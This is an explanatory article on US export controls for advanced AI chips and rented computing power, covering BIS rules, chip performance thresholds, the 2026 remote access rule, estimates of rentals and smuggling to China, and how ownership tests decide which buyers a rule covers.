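# Closing gaps in US export rules on AI computing power and frontier models

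## How US export rules treat chips, rented computing power and AI models

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and to other countries under a US arms embargo. The restrictions date from October 2022, and their stated aim is to keep foreign military and intelligence services from using such chips to develop weapons, plan operations and run mass surveillance. Chinese companies have continued to use American computing power and AI models. They have rented chips in data centers outside China, bought them through foreign subsidiaries, obtained smuggled ones, and trained their own models on the outputs of American models. Policymakers and companies now argue over which of these routes to close, how, and at whose expense. Following this debate requires some knowledge of export law, because a good part of what critics call evasion was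 legal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set out what commercial goods, software and technology need a license to be exported. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) notes that the Act treats American leadership in technology as a requirement of national security. Supporters of tighter chip controls can therefore quote the statute, as can people who fear that tight controls will make American firms lose their lead.

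### Exports, reexports and transfers

The EAR apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". It also covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016) defines a reexport as a shipment or transmission of a covered item from one foreign country to another, with a similar extension for technology and source code. *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country.

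A change in how equipment is used is an in-country transfer, even if the equipment stays where it is. For example, if a data center in Malaysia buys servers to run a bank's software and later uses them for another purpose, BIS can require a license for the change. The remote access rule of November 2026, BIS's attempt to deal with rented computing power, relies heavily on this definition.

An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no license. For goods made abroad, BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* requires determining first whether the regulations cover the item, then checking its classification, destination, end user and end use, any of which can trigger a license requirement. Classification and destination usually go together, since each entry on BIS's control list names the countries for which that product needs a license. A requirement can also depend on the end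 user. The Entity List, for example, names foreign parties to whom exports need a license, and since 2023 the chip controls have covered companies headquartered in China even when they operate in other countries. Other requirements depend on the end use. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), for instance, put a control on certain items meant for a supercomputer in China.

Exports that require a license can still be approved. BIS reviews applications under a published policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review with no presumption either way. The same chip can fall under any of these policies, depending on its destination and recipient.

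The places that matter most here are the restricted regions, meaning the countries in the EAR's Country Group D:5 (those under a US arms embargo) plus Macau. China is in the group, and export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). "Restricted" describes only a region's legal status, so a company from a restricted region may be in any line of business.

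### Which chips the rules cover

Two entries on the control list do most of the work. Entry 3A090 covers the chips themselves, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP, which BIS defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic calculation in running or training a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. In practice, one can multiply the data sheet's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the inputs. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

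Nvidia's H100, the chip behind many of the large models of 2023 and 2024, illustrates the formula. Lockwood's technical notes on Nvidia's processors list a peak of 989.4 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for the version used in large servers. Multiplying 989.4 by 16 gives about 15,830. At 8 bits the peak is 1,978.9 trillion, and multiplying 1,978.9 by 8 gives the same result. The formula includes bit length so that a chip doesn't score higher just because it can perform more operations per second on shorter numbers.

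NVIDIA's data sheet advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut for matrices that contain many zeros, and notes that speeds are half as high without it. BIS counts the lower, dense figure, so multiplying the advertised figure by 16 gives a TPP twice the correct value. The H100 also comes as a slower plug-in card, which has a TPP of about 12,100 based on figures from the *H100* page of the Tübingen ML Cloud, a German university computing service.

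Both are far over the line. BIS set these limits in October 2023:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters, counting only circuits that use modern, non-planar transistors. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 reaches the 5.92 limit if that area is about 270 square millimeters or less. Without a density test, a designer could split one powerful chip design into several smaller chips, each with a TPP under 4,800, and a buyer could wire them together. The rules are less strict for chips not designed or marketed for data centers. Those with a TPP below 4,800 fall outside the entry, which excludes most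 gaming hardware.

TPP can also be summed across chips. Ten H100s have a combined TPP of about 158,300. The remote access rule uses such totals to measure how much computing power a data center supplies.

These rules would matter little if they covered only goods made in the United States. The H100 is an American design, but TSMC, whose main plants are in Taiwan, makes it on a process that the Tübingen sheet lists as TSMC 4N. A finished chip can go from Taiwan to a customer in Asia without entering the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule (§ 734.9), a chip made abroad is still subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself such a product. All leading chip plants depend on American tools or design software at some stage, so the rule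 in effect covers every chip at this level.

In November 2024, the rule applied only to chips bound for certain groups of countries or for companies headquartered in a restricted region. It now applies to advanced AI chips wherever they are going. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept that worldwide scope in November 2026 while dropping most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the global licensing scheme of January 2025. A sale of H100s from Taiwan to Norway is therefore subject to US regulations, though that doesn't necessarily mean it needs a license.

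### Why renting was not an export

All of these rules cover items that are sent somewhere or transferred to someone. A customer who rents computing power sends data and a program to a data center, which runs the program and returns the results over the network, so the customer never receives a chip.

In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the EAR treated this sort of service, then new and known as grid or cloud computing. BIS replied in an advisory opinion (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009) that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

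The company had also asked who counts as the exporter when a customer takes the results of a computation out of the country. BIS answered in the letter that the customer gets the main benefit, so the provider would ordinarily not be the exporter. That answer looks more important now because, by the same reasoning, a foreign company could train a model on rented chips and take the finished weights (the numbers a model learns in training) abroad without making the provider an exporter. BIS was not thinking of model training when it wrote the letter in 2009.

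Even under the opinion, a provider that sent the customer non-public software or manuals could be exporting those items. A separate section of the EAR, which also applied to cloud providers, barred Americans from providing any service that they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries or chemical and biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the prohibition just by ignoring warning signs. But the company had also told BIS that it could not see what its customers ran, and a provider that cannot see this will seldom know enough to trigger the prohibition.

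BIS already had one rule on remote access. Nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use computers exported under a particular license exception, either in person or over a network. In the same 2009 letter, BIS decided that this restriction was impractical for clouds that spread jobs over many machines, since nobody could tell which user was on which system, and waived it for them.

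BIS treated software the same way five years later. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which answered a question about encryption products, dealt with foreign customers who used a program on a US server without downloading it. Because the customers sent in data and received processed data back, there was "no export of software", although BIS acknowledged that some technology might be exported in the process. Customers use AI models in much the same way through an API, an interface that lets them send prompts and receive answers while the model's weights stay on its owner's servers.

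The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), summarizes the long-standing position that hosting software for foreign users was not an export if they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. Wiley reads the 2026 rule as narrowing this carve-out without overturning it. BIS added a license requirement for the chips, which depends on whom the data center will serve, but did not declare computing power itself to be an export.

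Sending model weights abroad is different because a file leaves the country. The AI Diffusion Rule created a control entry for the weights of some advanced models, but BIS never enforced it and has since removed it.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

BIS released the first chip controls on October 7, 2022. They covered advanced chips, the equipment for making them, computers that contain them, and supercomputers in China. BIS issued the controls as an interim final rule, which lets an agency put a rule into force before taking comments. When companies complained about the speed, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

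A year later, BIS rewrote the rules and set the limits in the table above. It also extended the license requirement to more countries and, for the first time, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a restricted region, wherever they were buying. BIS set a presumption of denial for chips going to restricted regions and a presumption of approval for most of the other countries on the list, unless the buyer was headquartered in a restricted region.

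In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) proposed a much broader license requirement, covering exports of advanced AI chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models to any user in any destination, with exceptions for recipients the US government trusted. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Its text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty in that period about which parts still applied, because some only codified earlier BIS guidance.

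In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened the rules by replacing the presumption of denial for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and for the first time required licenses for chips in foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from restricted regions.

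### What people mean by a loophole

People in this debate use "loophole" for quite different things, and the remedies differ accordingly.

Sometimes the law never covered the conduct. The standard example is renting chips abroad under the 2009 opinion, which a bigger enforcement budget would not have stopped because no rule prohibited it. Closing such a gap takes a new rule or statute.

Some of what critics call loopholes is conduct the government considered and decided to allow. The January 2026 policy, as published in the Federal Register, attaches conditions to approval. For example, total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers, and the recipient must screen its own remote users. Critics may call this a loophole because they think it is a terrible trade, but their disagreement is with the policy itself. The remote access rule's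 exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users, is also a deliberate choice.

Some exports break the existing rules rather than exploit a gap in them, as when a trader declares a buyer in one country and ships the servers on to China without a license. More inspectors, better tracking and heavier penalties might help, but a new license requirement will mostly burden the people who already apply for licenses.

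A rule change can move the same act from one of these groups to another. The 2022 controls were based on destination, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in an uncontrolled country could buy advanced chips for use there. Since November 2023 the same purchase has required a license, and buying without one is a violation.

The legal status of remote access before the November rule is disputed. BIS's press release for the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to preventing companies from circumventing existing restrictions, which makes the earlier rentals sound faintly illicit. Wiley states that US export controls did not bar data centers from providing such access before the rule. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center deployments.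 The text of the 2009 opinion seems to favor the companies, at least where an operator bought its chips for a general business and rented some of them out. Their position is weaker where an operator filled a building with chips for one Chinese customer. Since 2023 the rules have required a license when a company from a restricted region is a party to the chip sale, and an "end-user" counts as a party. A sole tenant that takes every chip in the building from the first day looks much like an end user. The 2009 opinion does not settle that case, and BIS warned in it that different facts might lead to different obligations.

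## The routes to US computing power and how much each carries

The remedies differ by route, so anyone choosing among them needs to know roughly how much computing power Chinese companies get through each route. Recent estimates suggest that rentals abroad and smuggling each supplied between a fifth and a quarter of China's AI computing power in 2026. More precise figures are unreliable, and some published ranges are very wide.

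Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, calculates these by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. A B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, equals roughly 2.4 H100s. The measure ignores memory and software, so it probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips, which tend to be weaker on both.

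### The size of each route

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that 24% of Chinese companies' AI computing power came from remote access to data centers abroad and 22% from smuggled chips. *46% of China's AI Computing Power Depends on Nvidia Chips* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean news report, gives these figures and IFP's projected total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Each route would then supply about a million H100-equivalents. The 46% in the headline is the sum of the two shares, and it probably understates China's dependence on Nvidia because Chinese companies have also bought Nvidia chips legally.

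The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative founded by Konstantin Pilz, counted six routes in a December 2026 report. It estimated that data centers inside the United States provide about 13% of China's remote access, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*. If IFP's 24% includes those rentals, American data centers supply about 3% of China's AI computing power and data centers in other countries supply about 21%. The table combines the two estimates on that assumption. Its rows are divided by legal status, so they do not match the Center's six routes.

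| Route | Share of China's AI computing power, end of 2026 | Status before November 19, 2026 | Status since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips in third countries | about 21% | Legal, though disputed where one Chinese tenant fills a site | Licensed above a size threshold, with exemptions |
| Renting chips in the United States | about 3% | Legal | Legal |
| Smuggled chips | about 22% | Illegal | Illegal |
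| Buying permitted chips for use in China | part of the remaining 54% | Licensed | Licensed |
| Chips from Chinese designers | part of the remaining 54% | Legal, unless the manufacturer broke US rules | Same |
| Buying advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries | no separate estimate | Licensed, with a presumption of denial | Same |
| Linking desktop chips together | no separate estimate | Legal for chips below the performance limits | Same |

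The last row is a recent addition. Liu, in *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training*, cites three people with direct knowledge who said ByteDance (TikTok's Chinese parent) and other companies had found they could train models on large numbers of connected desktop chips. The exemption for less powerful chips not meant for data centers leaves part of this route open by design.

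Rentals look more important when measured by growth. Based on trends before the November rule, IFP expected China's total to grow by 4.2 million H100-equivalents, to 8.8 million, by the end of 2027. Remote access would have supplied 1.8 million of that increase, or 43%, by rising from 1 million to 2.8 million. Contracts already signed make at least some of this growth plausible. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider, and says Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity for five to seven years.

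SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, expects slower growth than IFP. According to Rogelberg, it forecasts that China's largest cloud companies will double their overseas data center leasing between 2026 and 2029, while IFP's figures show remote access nearly tripling in one year. Different units could explain some of the gap, since newer chips provide more computation in the same leased building. SemiAnalysis also made its forecast after the November rule, when operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

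A million smuggled H100-equivalents are a more lasting problem for the controls than a million rented ones, because Washington can cut off a rental by changing the rules for the operator, while a chip in Shenzhen keeps working whatever BIS does next. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, which seems about right for training a model but not for policy.

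Each route's share will also change as the rules change. Pilz told Rogelberg that smuggling networks will probably shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe now that the November rule requires licenses for shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. The table doesn't account for this kind of substitution, so estimates of how much computing power a new rule would deny China need to allow for it.

### How analysts count rented chips

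ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate adds up the chips China bought legally, smuggled, made or can reach remotely, for a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, written by a colleague, counts workloads instead and arrives at 2.8 million. The two writers did not share their numbers until both had finished, so the agreement offers some reassurance. But the second writer admits to a good deal of "vibes-based guessing" and says both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

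Rentals are the hardest part of the total to estimate, because chip sellers' records list the cloud company as the buyer and don't show who rents the chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the research group Epoch AI's figure of about 20 million H100-equivalents of American AI chips. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the chips that cloud companies have set aside for the leading US AI labs leaves about 11 million, shared by Chinese customers and all other renters worldwide.

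The remainder of 11 million is ten times IFP's estimate of Chinese remote access, so assigning 10% of it to the wrong customers would create an error as large as the estimate itself. The method can show that there is enough rentable hardware for China to use a great deal of it, but it reveals little about how much China does use.

Company disclosures give firmer numbers, but for much smaller quantities. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway* (Morales, 2026) traced one rental through the filings for a planned US stock listing by Nscale, a British cloud company. The filings didn't name ByteDance, but a supporting document listed Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, as a significant customer. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The 2,000 chips amount to about 5,000 H100-equivalents, or half a percent of IFP's total for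 remote access. Tencent's Japanese deal amounts to about 36,000 H100-equivalents, or between 3% and 4% of that total. An analyst would need to find dozens of deals like these to check the total, and operators with no plans to go public have little reason to publish anything.

Data center leases provide some of the missing information. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) uses SemiAnalysis's tracking of individual buildings to estimate data center capacity within China at over 24 gigawatts. Earlier published figures differed by a factor of 15, and the largest tenant files no US annual report. Even a perfect count of buildings would give only an upper limit on AI computing, since data centers also hold ordinary servers and some stand empty. For rentals abroad, a lease also doesn't show which chips are inside or whose programs run on them, only who pays for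 the space.

These weaknesses explain why the Center's range for one customer on one route, ByteDance in the United States, runs from 10,000 to 200,000 Blackwell chips. Its central figure of 60,000 is consistent with IFP's work. At 2.4 H100s each, 60,000 chips equal about 144,000 H100-equivalents. If ByteDance made up all of the 13% of remote access that comes from US data centers, total remote access would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. ByteDance makes up only most of that share, so the implied total is somewhat higher, but still close to IFP's one million.

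### How analysts count smuggled chips

Estimates of chip smuggling start from the cases that came to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) drew on indictments and investigative reporting, and found evidence of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, which allows for undetected smuggling, is 660,000, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Other counts based on known cases are also biased low; C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, says its own count almost certainly understates the volume.

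Epoch AI's median estimate puts smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's total computing power. The 300,000 documented H100-equivalents equal about a quarter of what China made or bought legally, which implies about 1.2 million from those sources. Smuggled chips would then be a fifth of the total at the low end of Epoch AI's range and well over half at the high end. IFP's 22% is near the low end, partly because IFP includes rented chips in its total and partly because its figure is for a later date.

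Trade records provide a check that doesn't depend on police work, because two governments' figures for the same trade should roughly match. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An eight-chip AI server costs very roughly $300,000 to $400,000, so the $3.2 billion gap would pay for 64,000 to 85,000 chips. Malaysia alone would then account for around a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate.

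SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds a much bigger discrepancy, with China recording 75 times more server imports by value from Taiwan than Taiwan says it ships there. Most of that gap can be explained without smuggling. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia is counted in China's imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's exports to China. The customs code also covers ordinary, unrestricted servers.

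Nanos and colleagues have better evidence in the prices. The shipments recorded for Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which only AI servers reach, and the average jumped in 2026. They put the value of the shipments at no less than about $11 billion for the year. At $400,000 per server, that would be 27,500 servers and 220,000 chips, or about half a million H100-equivalents if all the chips were B200s. Customs data still can't distinguish smuggled AI servers from licensed ones, so the total is better treated as an indication of scale than as a count of smuggled servers.

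SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in total ended up in China. This figure measures electricity, so it has to be converted into chips to compare it with Epoch AI's estimate. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could run a little over a million H100s. Blackwell chips do more work per watt, and an all-Blackwell fleet using the same power might match nearly two million H100s. Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025 plus half a million for 2026 comes to about 1.2 million, so the two estimates are closer than they first appear. SemiAnalysis is more confident than Epoch AI and calls the smuggling "undeniable". That is a fair description of whether smuggling happened, but the amount remains uncertain by a factor of two or three.

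### Licensed sales to China

China can also get advanced chips with Washington's permission. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 there, and the Bureau of Industry and Security implemented this through its January 15, 2026 rule, which introduced case-by-case review.

The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided they were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also about 15,830. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS names, is just under the TPP limit at about 20,900. Blackwell chips such as the B200, at about 36,000, are well over it.

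Besides meeting the shipment cap and the screening requirement, an applicant must certify that the sale will not cause delays for US customers, and that production for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for those customers. The applicant must also list any remote users who are located in China or seven other named countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. A Chinese cloud company could therefore have to give the US government most of its customer list.

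Before export, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application states. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the deal. It may test a sample from each batch if it chooses the sample itself. Testing guards against an exporter shipping faster chips than BIS approved. It can't show what happens to the chips after export, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls the license conditions difficult to audit once the chips are in China.

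The rule allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for shipments from a third country and for exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a place such as Singapore. ByteDance therefore has a better chance of a license for H200s in Beijing, where US officials can see very little, than for the same chips in Singapore. This fits poorly with the worry about military use, though one can defend it as a way to keep sales in a single supervised channel.

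Estimates of the maximum volume are similar. IFP (2026) calculated in March that the rule could permit up to a million chips, about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the cap at 890,000 and says that selling this many would raise China's total processing power by over 250% from its projected 2026 baseline. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the implied baseline is only about 350,000, which appears to be a single year's new supply. Measured against the 2.7 million in ChinaTalk's estimate, 890,000 chips would add about a third.

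Actual sales seem to have been well short of the cap, at least at first, and both governments contributed to the shortfall. Beijing had not yet approved H200 imports when Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* appeared. Chinese officials were telling AI labs to use domestic chips for running models and were considering H200s for advanced research. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* cites Reuters reporting that sales repeatedly stalled or shrank even after US approval. It also describes a Chinese fear that buying H200s would make the country's AI industry dependent on a supply Washington could cut off.

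Estimates of total computing power are consistent with large deliveries of licensed chips but don't prove that any took place. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and Chinese production at the end of 2025. IFP's 54% figure implies about 2.5 million a year later, and by IFP's March estimate Chinese factories would account for only about 250,000 of the increase. The remaining million or so could be licensed chips, or could equally reflect a difference in how IFP and Epoch AI count older chips.

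Over the next year or two, licensed H200s would mostly add to China's supply of AI computing power, because Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, already sells every chip it can make. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 because Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese buyers who can't get Nvidia chips will build up Nvidia's Chinese rivals, and over a decade they may well be right. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese suppliers hold 41% of the country's AI server market and Nvidia 55%, down from the 95% Nvidia claimed for 2022.

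Members of Congress have tried several ways to stop or limit the sales. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies serve US customers first, but Congress left it out of the defense bill of December 2025, and BIS's supply conditions partly overlap with it. The SAFE CHIPS Act, which Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced that month, would replace BIS's judgment with a fixed limit. For 30 months, the Commerce Department would have to refuse licenses for chips better than those China could already buy. Representative Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would leave BIS in charge but treat chip sales more like arms sales, with notice to Congress and a period in which it could block them. This approach suits members who distrust this administration's decisions but don't want to write chip specifications into law.

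### What BIS was looking for in August 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, brought out a model called Kimi K3, and its benchmark scores came close to those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and also using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later, BIS's enforcement arm began reviewing how Chinese AI companies access Nvidia hardware overseas, according to Bloomberg reporting recounted in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

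The reviewers were drawing up two lists of countries. The first covered countries with black markets that move restricted chips into China, which is ordinary work for an enforcement office. The second, covering countries where Chinese companies use the chips remotely, was more unusual because remote access was legal at the time and officers had no violation to pursue. Such a list is mainly useful for deciding where a future rule should apply.

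The review also conflicted with the administration's other decisions. The Commerce Department had earlier shelved a draft rule to curb chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand over fears of diversion. Trump had approved exports of the H200, which his own officials said was being smuggled. It was also unclear whether BIS, whose powers developed around physical goods, could regulate cloud contracts at all. The House had passed a bill to give it that authority, but the Senate had not. In November BIS went ahead without the bill and introduced new license requirements for four Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia and Thailand.

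## Deciding which companies a rule covers

A company can be Chinese in one sense and Singaporean in another, so every license requirement has to define whose purchases it covers. A regulator can go by where the buyer is located, where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, who owns how much of it, or whether its name is on a list. The choice matters a lot for a company like Kallang Compute, an invented cloud firm in Singapore that wants to buy H100 servers. A holding company in the Cayman Islands owns 60% of Kallang, and a company in Shanghai owns 60% of the holding company. Singaporean investors hold the rest.

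### Location and headquarters

Location is the simplest test to apply, because the seller only needs to know where the goods are going. It is also the easiest to get around. Under the October 2022 controls, for example, Kallang could have bought its H100s without a license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security can widen this test by adding places. Its remote access rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Kallang now needs a license because of its location alone, but so does a Singapore university with no Chinese owners. Morrison Foerster explains that buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the sale.

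The headquarters test, which BIS has applied to advanced AI chips since November 2023, depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is based, not on the delivery address. Kallang's chain of majority owners ends in Shanghai, so it would need a license whether the chips went to Norway or Singapore. The buyer's line of business makes no difference either, so a Shanghai hospital group's clinic in Dubai needs the same license as an arms maker's laboratory.

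The AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into the same section as a worldwide license requirement. BIS then declined to enforce the worldwide requirement, which left many sellers unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that the headquarters requirement had applied all along. BIS pointed sellers to its procedure for disclosing their own violations, but allowed bona fide data center operators to keep using chips they already had. Tom's Hardware covered a report claiming that Chinese-owned units abroad had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips through this gap.

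BIS has never made the test precise. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) and the 2026 guidance both use "headquartered" and "ultimate parent" without defining them. BIS almost certainly doesn't mean the place of incorporation, because Alibaba and Tencent are both incorporated in the Cayman Islands but run their businesses from China. The natural reading of "headquartered" is where executives run the company, but a seller and BIS could disagree about where that is.

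The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advises exporters to trace their customers' ultimate beneficial owners, wherever those customers operate. An exporter can do this in minutes for a Tencent subsidiary. For Kallang, the exporter would have to find out who owns a private Cayman company, and would depend heavily on what Kallang chose to disclose.

### Names on a list

Checking a name against a list is nearly as easy as checking an address, and a list can include a company in any country. But officials must identify each company before they can list it.

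A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. It needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee adds a company by majority vote and removes one by unanimous vote. Once a company is listed, sellers need a license for transactions to which it is a party. Some entries cover every item subject to the EAR, including ordinary office equipment, and others cover only items on the control list. Each entry also sets its own policy for reviewing license applications.

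Under Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, the Pentagon lists companies that it considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The main legal consequence is that Section 805 of the fiscal 2024 act bars the Pentagon from contracting with listed companies from June 30, 2026, and from buying their products through other suppliers starting a year later. An American company can still sell to a listed company without an export license unless another rule requires one, but a prudent seller will treat the listing as a reason to check the customer more carefully.

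Before September 2025, putting the Shanghai company at the top of Kallang's chain on the Entity List would not have put Kallang under the same restrictions. BIS applied a "legally distinct" standard, under which a listing covered a company's branches in the same country but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. A branch in another country, such as a sales office in Malaysia, was also outside the listing unless BIS had listed it too or the seller had information that the goods were meant for the listed company.

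### The Affiliates Rule of September 2025

BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, replaced that standard on September 29, 2025. It extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. The same change applied to a separate list of military end users and to some parties under Treasury sanctions. BIS took the 50% threshold from the Treasury, which had long used it for sanctions.

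BIS applies the ownership threshold at each link in the chain, so Kallang would be restricted if the Shanghai company were listed, even though that company's indirect share of Kallang is only 36% (60% of 60%). The holding company would be restricted because a listed company owns at least half of it, and Kallang would be restricted because the holding company owns at least half of Kallang. In a chain with three links of exactly 50%, the last firm would still be restricted, although the listed company's share of it would be only an eighth. The law firm Davis Polk expects BIS to treat indirect ownership much as the Treasury does. On that reading, Kallang would not be restricted if a listed company owned 49% of a holding company that owned all of Kallang, even though 49% is a larger share than 36%.

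Restrictions on a listed company extend to its subsidiaries but not to its parents. Control without ownership does not trigger the restrictions, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, although a large minority stake or a shared board member is a "red flag" that requires the seller to investigate further. A seller that knows a listed company owns part of its customer but can't find out how much must get a license or qualify for an exception. Liability is strict, so a seller who didn't know about the ownership has still broken the rule, though BIS considers knowledge when it sets the penalty.

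The Affiliates Rule added relatively little to the controls on advanced AI chips, because the headquarters test already covered majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies, whether or not the parent was listed. The rule mattered more for other items those subsidiaries might buy, and for listed companies based outside the restricted regions.

The rule was in force for six weeks. The United States agreed to suspend it in a trade deal with China announced on November 1, 2025, and BIS suspended it from November 10, 2025 through November 9, 2026 (International Trade Insights, 2025). The law firm Paul Weiss (2025) expected the suspension to cover the whole rule, so it would also benefit subsidiaries of listed companies from countries other than China.

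BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed four days before the one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end, prolonged it to January 10, 2027. BIS gave no reason and put off considering public comments on the rule until a later rulemaking. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce, which fits with how the suspension began. The legally distinct standard therefore still applied in early December 2026, with the Affiliates Rule due to return in January unless BIS acts again. The suspension did not affect the headquarters test, and BIS based the remote access rule on that test ten days after the extension took effect.

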